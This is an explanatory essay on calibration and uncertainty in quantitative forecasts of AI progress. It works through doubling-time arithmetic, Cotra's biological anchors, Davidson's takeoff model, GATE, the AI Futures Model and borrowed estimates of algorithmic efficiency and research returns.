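# Calibration and uncertainty in quantitative models of AI progress

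## Two meanings of calibration and three kinds of uncertainty

Quantitative models of AI progress are sets of equations that turn trends in computing power, research effort and test results into dates for milestones. One milestone is the automated coder, the AI Futures Project's name for an AI system that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Modellers usually run the equations many times with different inputs, then report the median year and the range that holds the middle 80% of the runs.

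People use "calibration" to mean two different things. Suppose a model's forecast for the first automated coder has a median of 2032 and an 80% range of 2028 to 2045 (invented figures). In the first sense, the forecast is calibrated if ranges produced in this way contain the true date about eight times in ten. Nobody can check this against a track record, because the first automated coder can arrive only once. Modellers instead choose sensible inputs and check whether the model reproduces a few past figures, and they call this adjustment calibration too.

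### Parameter calibration and forecast calibration

Kydland and Prescott (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, explain the older sense of "calibration" with a thermometer. The maker marks the mercury's level as 0 in icy water and 100 in boiling water, relying on mercury expanding almost linearly between the two. Economists treat a model economy in much the same way. They already know the answers to some questions, and they may have to vary the model's parameters (the fixed numbers in its equations) until it gives roughly those answers. This older sense, parameter calibration, means setting a model's parameters from outside estimates, judgement or agreement with chosen past figures.

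Kydland and Prescott insist that calibrating a model is not estimation, because the modeller is not trying to measure something in the world. This is awkward for forecasting, because a number picked to make the model match lacks the margin of error that normally comes with a statistical estimate. A modeller who wants a range around that number has to supply the range too.

Like the thermometer, a calibrated model may be unreliable outside the range for which it was calibrated. The thermometer's scale is accurate between 0 and 100 degrees because the maker checked both ends and had a theory for the range between them. Those two checks alone don't establish whether the scale is still right at 300 degrees. Most forecasts of AI milestones have the same problem, because the modeller sets the parameters using existing systems and then asks about far more capable ones.

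Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, count a forecasting method as calibrated if events with a stated probability p happen with frequency p. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked this for the broadcaster's forecasts at 42 US locations over 14 months. Near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the forecasts were biased towards rain, especially in the warm season. Forecasts for more than a few days ahead were less reliable than those for the next day or two. The same forecaster can therefore be well calibrated at some lead times or probability ranges and poorly calibrated at others.

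*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the predictions and the events that follow, so inspecting a model's equations is not enough to establish it. The paper also calls for forecasts to be sharp, which roughly means that their ranges should be narrow. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

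A model with calibrated parameters can easily produce uncalibrated forecasts. If a quantity's values in 2022 and 2025 are known, a modeller can choose parameters that make a steady exponential, a steepening curve or a flattening curve pass exactly through both points. The three curves give different dates for any later milestone, so at most one of them can be right.

In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) reports that he and a colleague fitted several neural networks to part of the airline data, a well-known time series, and tested them on the rest. The typical error in the test period was about twice the error in the fitting period. The ratio was larger for the more complicated networks, which had fit the earlier data more closely. An analyst who estimated the likely forecast errors from the quality of the fit would have drawn ranges about half as wide as needed.

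Forecasts of AI milestones have no test period to check them against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, notes that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence because it is a one-time event that has not occurred. It adds that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. The Weather Channel's record shows a mild version of the same problem within a single week.

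### The simplest model: a doubling time and a threshold

Most of the problems a forecast range can have appear even in a model with one equation. The model uses the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%, sometimes 80%). Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, though the system may finish in minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth in the more recent data.

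Let H₀ be today's horizon and T the doubling time in months. If the trend holds, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

The modeller now names a threshold H*, the horizon at which the milestone arrives. Setting H(t) equal to H*, dividing by H₀ and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the waiting time:

t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and T is the number of months each one takes. With a horizon of 16 hours, a threshold of 2,048 hours (about one working year) and a doubling time of seven months, seven doublings remain and the milestone is 49 months away. The two horizons were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

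Evaluators measure H₀, with some error, by running a system on tasks whose human completion times they know or have estimated. T comes from the slope of a line through data on past systems, and using it for future systems assumes that the trend will continue. H* is a guess, because nobody has yet watched an AI system replace a coding staff and recorded its horizon at the time. One person might defend a threshold of a month's work, while another would want many years' worth.

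If the true H₀ is half the measured value, the formula puts the milestone one doubling, or seven months, later. Adding a month to T also delays it by seven months, one for each doubling left, so this delay grows with the distance to the threshold. H*, the input with the least evidence behind it, can move the date the most, since a hundredfold disagreement about it amounts to 6.6 doublings, or just under four years.

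### Parameters, structure and chance

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the numbers in a given set of equations. *Adaptive numerical designs for the calibration of computer codes*, a 2015 paper on slow computer simulations, defines it in much the same way. In the doubling model it covers T, H₀ and H*. It is often a minor worry when the parameters come from a long run of data. Chatfield puts its effect on forecast ranges at the order of 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and thinks it could matter for series shorter than about 50. But H* is a guess, and it doesn't improve as the series gets longer. Choosing a range for it by intuition isn't a safe solution either, because Chatfield reads the evidence as showing that intervals set by judgement are generally too narrow.

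Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the equations are right. The doubling model assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If each took 10% less time than the last, the seven doublings in the example would take about 37 months instead of 49, and if each took 10% more, they would take about 66. All three versions start with a seven-month doubling, and an analyst with a short and noisy record could hardly tell them apart.

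Process noise is the chance variation in progress that would remain even if someone knew the equations and parameters exactly. For example, a large training run might fail, a chip shipment might arrive late, or a researcher might find a method two years before anyone else would have. Chatfield uses engineers' terms to split a series into signal, which is the predictable part, and noise. The doubling formula includes only the signal, because it calculates a single date from three numbers and has no term for chance.

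Scientists who work with computer simulations divide up their errors in a similar way. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes the framework that Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001, in which a physical observation equals the model's output at the best parameter values, plus a discrepancy between the model and reality, plus an error term. The discrepancy corresponds to structural uncertainty, but the error term represents measurement error rather than process noise. Measurement error can make two tests of the same AI system disagree. Adding test tasks would reduce that error, but not the year-to-year variation of progress itself around its trend.

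Chatfield retells a case from the statistician David Draper that illustrates how large structural uncertainty can be. Draper examined ten econometric models for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of their ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper's audit suggested that only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part that analysts count. The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because it comes from one price in an unusually turbulent market, and ten models missing the same number count as one failure. Still, the case shows that several teams can each attach an interval to a respectable model and all the intervals can miss.

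### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Chatfield uses the term "confidence interval" only for a range around a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a growth rate. A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. Someone who rolls a die ten thousand times can estimate its average as very close to 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6, and more rolls won't narrow that range.

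A statistician's blog post, freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), lists five sources of error in forecasting a series:

- random individual errors
- error in the estimated parameters
- uncertainty about settings such as how many past values the model uses
- doubt about whether the model was right for the past
- doubt about whether it will go on being right

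A confidence interval usually covers only the error in the estimated parameters, while a prediction interval should cover every source of uncertainty. Process noise counts as random individual error, and doubts about the model's settings, past and future count as structural uncertainty.

If the past trend gives a confidence interval of six to eight months for T, the doubling formula places the milestone between 42 and 56 months away. This range is still only the confidence interval for T, converted into time to the milestone, though it is easily mistaken for a forecast range. It assumes that the threshold H* is known, growth is exactly exponential and there is no process noise. If each doubling may also take up to 10% less or more time than the one before, the range widens to about 31 to 76 months. That calculation still fixes H* and leaves out process noise.

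Chatfield finds that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, with more than 5% of later observations falling outside intervals that should contain 95% of them. He also acknowledges that realistic 95% intervals can be so wide that they are of little practical use except to show how uncertain the future is. For example, a range of dates from next year to the end of the century might well be calibrated, but few people could plan around it.

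### Effective compute and the main models

In the doubling formula, the horizon grows over time regardless of investment or staffing. Larger models tie progress to its inputs. Many use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a training run uses ten times the computation of a base-year run, and newer methods need only a fifth as much computation for the same performance, its effective compute is 50 times the base-year figure. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading systems has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The efficiency gain is harder to observe, particularly when companies keep their methods private.

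Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses a similar anchor and adds the speed-up in research as AI systems take over more research tasks. GATE (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, combines AI development with a model of automation across the economy. The timelines model for the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting group FutureSearch, draws on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Model (December 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, extrapolates those horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, then models progress from there to superintelligence.

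## How the models turn compute and research effort into a date

The doubling formula takes a growth rate and a threshold. Cotra's Biological Anchors model also takes both, but its threshold is an amount of computation, and its growth rate combines separate forecasts for spending, hardware and algorithms.

### Biological anchors: a requirement and a budget

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecasts when an AI project could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimates how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, then how much a project could buy in each later year.

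For most of her estimates, the training requirement is a product:

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the length of one example in subjective seconds. It is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished system can do.

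Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 operations a second, and her central estimate for F is ten times higher. P comes to about 3 × 10^14, because she assumes the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks. She bases the exponent α, about 0.8, on theory and on data about how existing models scale. She has no such guide for H, which she names as her biggest source of uncertainty. H might be one second or several years, and because it multiplies everything else, a millionfold difference in H changes the requirement by the same factor.

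She therefore spreads her probability over six hypotheses. The weights in the table are hers, and the rounded medians come from a visual guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The formula, with H up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
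| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

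Even the anchors that look like simple counts involve considerable judgement. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for 32 years performs about 10^24 operations, but Cotra centres the lifetime hypothesis about a thousand times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

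She uses evidence from existing AI systems to cut off the low end of the distributions. She gives almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 operations, roughly what it took to train AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II. Between 10^23 and 10^27, she reduces the probability by less and less as the requirement rises. She reasons that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. The cut removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one, and very little of the others.

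The amount of computation a project can afford in a given year is its spending, times the operations a dollar buys, times the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. According to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra assumes that spending doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution below the amount a project can afford. Her median is about 2050. She assumes no transformative AI this century if none of the hypotheses holds, so the forecast for 2100 can't exceed 90%.

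Suppose, with invented figures, that a project can afford 10^23 operations today and that this amount grows tenfold every two years. The project would reach the short-horizon median after 18 years, the medium one after 23 and the long one after 28, so a hundred-thousandfold difference in the compute requirement becomes a ten-year difference in the date. If the amount grew tenfold every year instead, all three waits would halve. But the model puts no ranges around its growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was probably overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices.

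The model's estimate of available compute rests on measured trends, though nobody knows how long they will last. Its estimate of required compute uses some data on how networks scale, but the central value comes from an analogy with biology and the spread comes from Cotra's weights.

### The Full Takeoff Model: automation before the threshold

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the pace of research until it reaches the threshold. A system that could do half of all research work would not change the growth rates. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model drops this assumption. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents it as a growth model that combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation.

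Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent. The growth rates of the three factors therefore add. If software quality and operations per dollar each double in a year while spending quadruples, effective compute doubles four times, to 16 times its starting level.

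In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson replaces the threshold with a range. It runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform all of them. His best guess is that AGI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the 20% level. He interpolates between these two points to estimate the requirements for AI that can do 40% or 70% of tasks.

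AI systems that can do some hardware and software research tasks add to the work of human researchers, so chips and algorithms improve faster. Spending also accelerates as AGI approaches. All of this raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. If effective compute grew at a steady tenfold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take four years, but the feedback shortens that. Davidson's main measure is this crossing time, from AI doing 20% of tasks to 100%, though the model also gives a date for AGI.

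The Full Takeoff Model still uses Cotra's method to estimate the compute required for AGI, so it keeps that method's weakest input. It also adds another input, the size of the gap. Davidson chose a factor of 10,000 for the gap when nobody had observed an AI system at either end of it.

### The research equation

A model with this feedback needs a rule for how research effort becomes better software. Most use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

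dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software relative to a base year, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is research effort, which may come from people, AI systems or the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, describes how well research can run in parallel. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β, which is above 0, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also includes a constant for the productivity of each researcher, which a choice of units can set to 1.

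Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = E^λ / A^β

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%. Each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, a fall of about 24%, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate, which means λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times g. Rearranging gives

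g = (λ/β) × growth rate of E = r × growth rate of E

With r = 1.5, research effort growing at 20% a year sustains efficiency growth of 30% a year. If hiring stops, progress slows towards zero, whatever the value of r.

Full automation changes this because better software now produces more research labour. A fixed stock of chips, C, can run twice as many AI researchers if each needs half the computation. Ord writes the labour supply as C × A, and putting that in place of E gives

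dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

g = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β through harder ideas. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, the labour effect wins and growth accelerates. At r = 1 the two cancel and growth stays exponential. Below 1, efficiency keeps improving but ever more slowly. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

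Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With the illustrative values, this factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Swapping the values of λ and β makes each doubling take about 15% longer than the last.

The ratio r determines only whether growth speeds up. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, r is still 1.5, but each doubling is 19% shorter than the one before instead of 13%, so two modellers who agree on r can still predict different dates.

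Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation is supposed to fit only until some limit takes over. He also shows that growth jumps straight from exponential to reaching infinity in finite time only because the equation uses a power of A. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum has no limit. Past data could hardly distinguish this equation from one with a power slightly above 1. Ord adds that reaching infinity in finite time requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to approach zero. If training a new system always takes at least a month, the doublings eventually have to stop speeding up.

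A larger dispute is about what belongs in E. The derivation treats research effort as labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiment compute were the only input and its supply were fixed, E would no longer rise with A, and growth would slow even with r above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the limited data weigh against a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about ways around a compute shortage and points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient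 too. Until this dispute is settled, r above 1 is best read as a condition for acceleration when labour is the bottleneck.

### GATE: investment inside the model

*GATE* (2025) has three modules. In the first, investment produces effective compute. In the second, effective compute automates tasks. In the third, automation raises economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model uses the research equation twice, once for software and once for hardware.

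The documentation by Epoch AI, which built the model, gives the growth rate of software efficiency S as

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ(S)

Here φ is the β of the previous equation, and I is money invested in research rather than a number of researchers. The modellers choose θ so that the predicted growth matches the growth observed today, which is a simple case of parameter calibration. Λ slows growth as efficiency approaches an assumed maximum, falling from 1 to 0 in proportion to the distance left on a logarithmic scale. If the maximum gain were a millionfold, Λ would halve growth after the first thousandfold. Software efficiency therefore can't grow without limit in GATE, even with r above 1.

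In GATE, the stock of chips grows with investment and shrinks as chips wear out. Expanding it quickly costs more per chip, and the need to get rid of heat limits how large it can grow. Multiplying the stock by S gives effective compute, which is divided between training AI systems and running them. The share of tasks automated stays flat until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100%. If this rise ran from 10^27 to 10^35 operations (invented figures), every tenfold increase would automate another 12.5% of tasks. Using more compute to run a system can substitute for some of the training compute.

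Automating most tasks may not transform the economy in GATE, because the model treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose every task has one worker, AI then provides unlimited labour for half the tasks, and the workers on the other half stay put. With a moderate degree of complementarity (ρ = −1 in GATE's notation), effective labour only doubles. At 90% automation it is ten times the original, and it becomes unlimited only when every task is automated. If displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, as GATE assumes by default, the gains come sooner.

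Cotra extended a spending trend, whereas GATE calculates the investment that would be best for a representative household over time. The standard version assumes that the planner choosing this investment has perfect foresight. Real investors don't, so an optional extension makes the planner unsure how much compute automation needs and lets it learn from events. This extension represents investors' uncertainty within a scenario, but it doesn't give the user a range of dates. *GATE* presents the whole model as a tool for exploring scenarios.

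The best-supported parts of GATE are its starting values, such as current growth in efficiency. Its straight-line relationship between compute and automated tasks is an assumption, and its estimate of the compute needed for full automation again comes from the biological-anchors approach. The model also leaves out limits on training data, the appearance of new tasks and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

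### The AI Futures Model: from coding to superintelligence

By 2025, the AI Futures Project's modellers judged that trends in test results had become better evidence of how much compute AGI needs than comparisons with the brain. To set the threshold, they start from METR's time horizon at 80% success, but treat it as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time.

Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months while effective compute grew tenfold a year (again an invented figure). Each tenfold increase in compute then corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon. If money or chips run short and the next tenfold increase takes two years, the horizon will double only every 14 months. If AI speeds up research so much that the next tenfold increase takes six months, the doubling time will fall to three and a half months. The conversion lets the model account for changes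 in investment and automation, but it assumes that effective compute drove the past trend and will keep doing so at a predictable rate.

The modellers prefer a curve on which each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute than the one before. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and that its horizon will then be infinite, so the curve must reach infinity at a finite amount of effective compute. This argument shows that the curve must bend upwards, but not where. Users can choose a plain exponential instead, which made the forecast date for the automated coder five years later when Kokotajlo tried it with his other settings unchanged.

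The model runs in three stages, with the same equations throughout.

**Stage 1** ends with the automated coder. The modellers define it as AI that would let a present-day project dismiss all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using at most 5% of its compute to run the AI. They have to guess what time horizon such an AI would need. Kokotajlo has wondered whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings.

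AI already does part of the coding before that point. The model combines human and AI coding with the same kind of formula that GATE uses for tasks, and the modellers set one of the formula's free parameters to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Faster coding lets a project implement experiments sooner, which raises software efficiency, effective compute and then the horizon. But the experiments still need chips, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a limited factor, with a 90% range of about 2 to 200.

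**Stage 2** goes from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete in AI development. This stage adds research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters so much because it raises the value of each experiment, so progress can speed up even when the number of experiments is fixed. The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste already is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. Research taste has no METR-style series, so the modellers estimate its improvement from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various other measures.

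**Stage 3** runs from the point where AI has taken over all of the research to superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. A condition similar to r above 1 applies here. Ideas get harder to find while taste improves, and the modellers calculate which effect is stronger if compute and coding stay fixed. With their median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so improvements in taste alone don't cause runaway growth. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get shorter. Compute keeps growing in the full model, which speeds up this stage in either case. The results range from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that fizzles out, so that further progress has to wait for more chips.

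The modellers say that only some of their parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Most of the data is for the first stage, where it covers the horizon trend and past compute growth, and the guesses matter more in later stages. Kokotajlo therefore trusts the model less on the speed of the later stages than on the date of the automated coder. The equations have no separate term for the supply of training data, which implicitly improves in proportion to algorithms.

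The four models differ as much in what they produce as in how they work:

| Model | Main inputs | Anchor | Output | Probability distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Spending, hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency | Computation in brains and evolution | Chance that training transformative AI is affordable by each year | Yes, mainly from the uncertain requirement |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | The same, plus the effects of automation on research and spending | Biological anchors, with a guessed 10,000-fold gap | Date of AGI and time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Yes, from runs with many sets of inputs |
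| GATE (2025) | Returns to research, investment costs, physical limits, complementarity of tasks | Biological anchors | Paths for automation, investment and economic output | No, only scenarios |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Compute and staffing forecasts, coding automation, research taste | METR's 80% time horizon | Dates from the automated coder to superintelligence | Yes, from Monte Carlo sampling (many runs with randomly drawn parameters) |

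## Parameters taken from outside estimates

The modellers measured few of their inputs themselves. GATE, for example, takes the compute needed for full automation from Cotra, the returns to hardware research from Davidson, and one exponent from a study of Stockfish, a chess program. Borrowing an estimate saves work, and it also means that nobody has adjusted the number to get a desired result from the new model.

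Economists have long disagreed about whether it is sound to take a model's parameters from outside estimates. Kydland and Prescott, who compared calibration to marking a thermometer, accepted the practice. In 1996 Lars Hansen and James Heckman objected that estimates do not carry over between models. An estimate depends on the equation and data behind it, and the same name may refer to a different quantity in another model. For example, a firm that budgets for city deliveries using a car's fuel consumption on the motorway will underestimate its fuel bill, even if the motorway figure is accurate.

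A number taken from an outside estimate may measure a different quantity from the one used in the model, or cover a period that has ended. Modellers often drop its margin of error, and they may already count part of the same gain elsewhere in the model. All of these problems have occurred with estimates of algorithmic progress.

### How fast algorithms improve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a threefold gain means reaching that level with a third of the compute.

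Researchers can't usually observe gains from better algorithms directly. They estimate how much compute went into each system and how well it performs, then credit algorithms with whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Any error in the compute estimates therefore affects the estimate for algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for systems released since 2024 are uncertain.

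The table combines estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues with two that Chan and colleagues use. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Efficiency of pretraining at small scale |
| 2.5 times | Efficiency of pretraining at the largest scale |
| 2.5 times | Training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text (a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026) |
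| 3 times | Efficiency of pretraining in general |
| 3.5 times | Efficiency of the whole development process, from a 2025 estimate |
| About 6 times | Efficiency of training from software improvements alone (doubling every 4.5 months) |
| 10 times | Efficiency of the whole development process, from a 2026 estimate |
| 9 to 900 times | Fall in the price of running a model at a given capability, including cheaper hardware |

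The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold estimate leaves out everything after pretraining, such as further training on particular skills. The sixfold one comes from the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Price declines depend heavily on which capability the researcher picks, and are partly due to better chips. Definitions don't explain all of the spread, because two estimates for the whole process still differ by a factor of almost three. Cunningham and colleagues take the higher one from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in a newsletter for more informal and opinionated pieces.

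A modeller can misuse any of these numbers even if the number is right. Adding a separate term for later training to the tenfold rate counts that training twice, and using the threefold rate without such a term leaves that training out.

Over five years, algorithmic efficiency rises 243-fold if it grows threefold a year and 7,776-fold if it grows sixfold, a 32-fold difference. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute rises about 250,000-fold at the slower rate and 8 million-fold at the faster one. The choice of rate has a smaller effect on forecast dates, since effective compute still reaches the 8 million-fold mark after 6.4 years at the slower rate instead of five. If training compute stopped growing, a 7,776-fold gain from algorithms alone would take five years at the sixfold rate and more than eight at the threefold rate.

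The period an estimate comes from also matters. In 2020, Cotra assumed a doubling every two to three years, which gives a three- to sixfold gain over five years. The estimate of threefold growth per year gives a 243-fold gain over the same five years. Cotra's figure drew on the evidence she had then, but a model that still used it today would be badly out of date.

Even a single model can use different rates of algorithmic progress. *GATE* cites past progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, to estimate how far algorithms could eventually improve. But it sets the initial growth of software efficiency at 70% a year, which is at most about a doubling, whether compounded annually or continuously.

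### Gains that depend on more compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the same proportional gain in either counts equally. But some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which yields large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute. If growth in compute made some of the algorithmic progress possible, a forecaster who multiplies the two growth rates counts part of compute's contribution twice, once as compute and again as algorithms.

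Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two equations for capability C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The second equation is a deliberately extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose compute rises tenfold and capability rises a hundredfold. An analyst who uses the first equation attributes a tenfold gain to algorithms and expects them to keep raising capability even if compute stops growing. Under the second equation, capability can't exceed T², so once it reaches that level, better algorithms can't raise it further without more compute.

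While A and T grow together, the two equations fit the same history equally well. Evidence from different scales can distinguish the equations, so the estimates of 1.5-fold progress in small training runs and 2.5-fold in large ones are useful. Cunningham and colleagues think these estimates rule out the simple product. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

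Progress might not stall with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept getting more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems working with a fixed supply might instead look for improvements that make better use of small runs. Historical data can't settle this, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough to test it.

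The effect of a mistake about algorithmic progress also depends on where the model's threshold comes from. Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months while training compute grew 4.5-fold a year. A modeller who thinks algorithms improved threefold a year will conclude that each tenfold increase in effective compute brought about 1.5 doublings, while one who assumes sixfold progress will get 1.2. If the past growth rates continue, a milestone seven doublings away will take 49 months under either assumption, because the error in interpreting the past cancels the error in projecting the future. But if training compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the assumed rate, the milestone will take about 9.7 years with threefold progress and 7.5 with sixfold.

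An error in the assumed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency partly cancels out in the AI Futures Model, because the model estimates its threshold from past effective compute, which depends on the same rate. Cotra's biological anchors model derives its threshold from brains and evolution instead, so the full error affects the forecast date.

Some modellers simply assume how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent progress to each, then simulates a future in which only software improves. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software's share would be about 42% if algorithms improved threefold a year and 60% if they improved tenfold. Half is a reasonable guess within that range, but the choice determines how much of the past rate of progress continues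 in the simulation when compute stops growing.

### Returns to research

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the research equation, which makes r about 1.4, high enough for progress to speed up after full automation. They got these exponents by averaging the central estimates for three sub-fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

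Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in each sub-field. This count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and widening the sub-field to include them brings in others who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r if the number of authors counted grew at a different rate from the number of people who contributed. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise.

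The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three sub-fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so the data are compatible with research that slows down after full automation. Chan and colleagues report the intervals in a note and call the uncertainty substantial, but they calculate the speed-up using only the averages.

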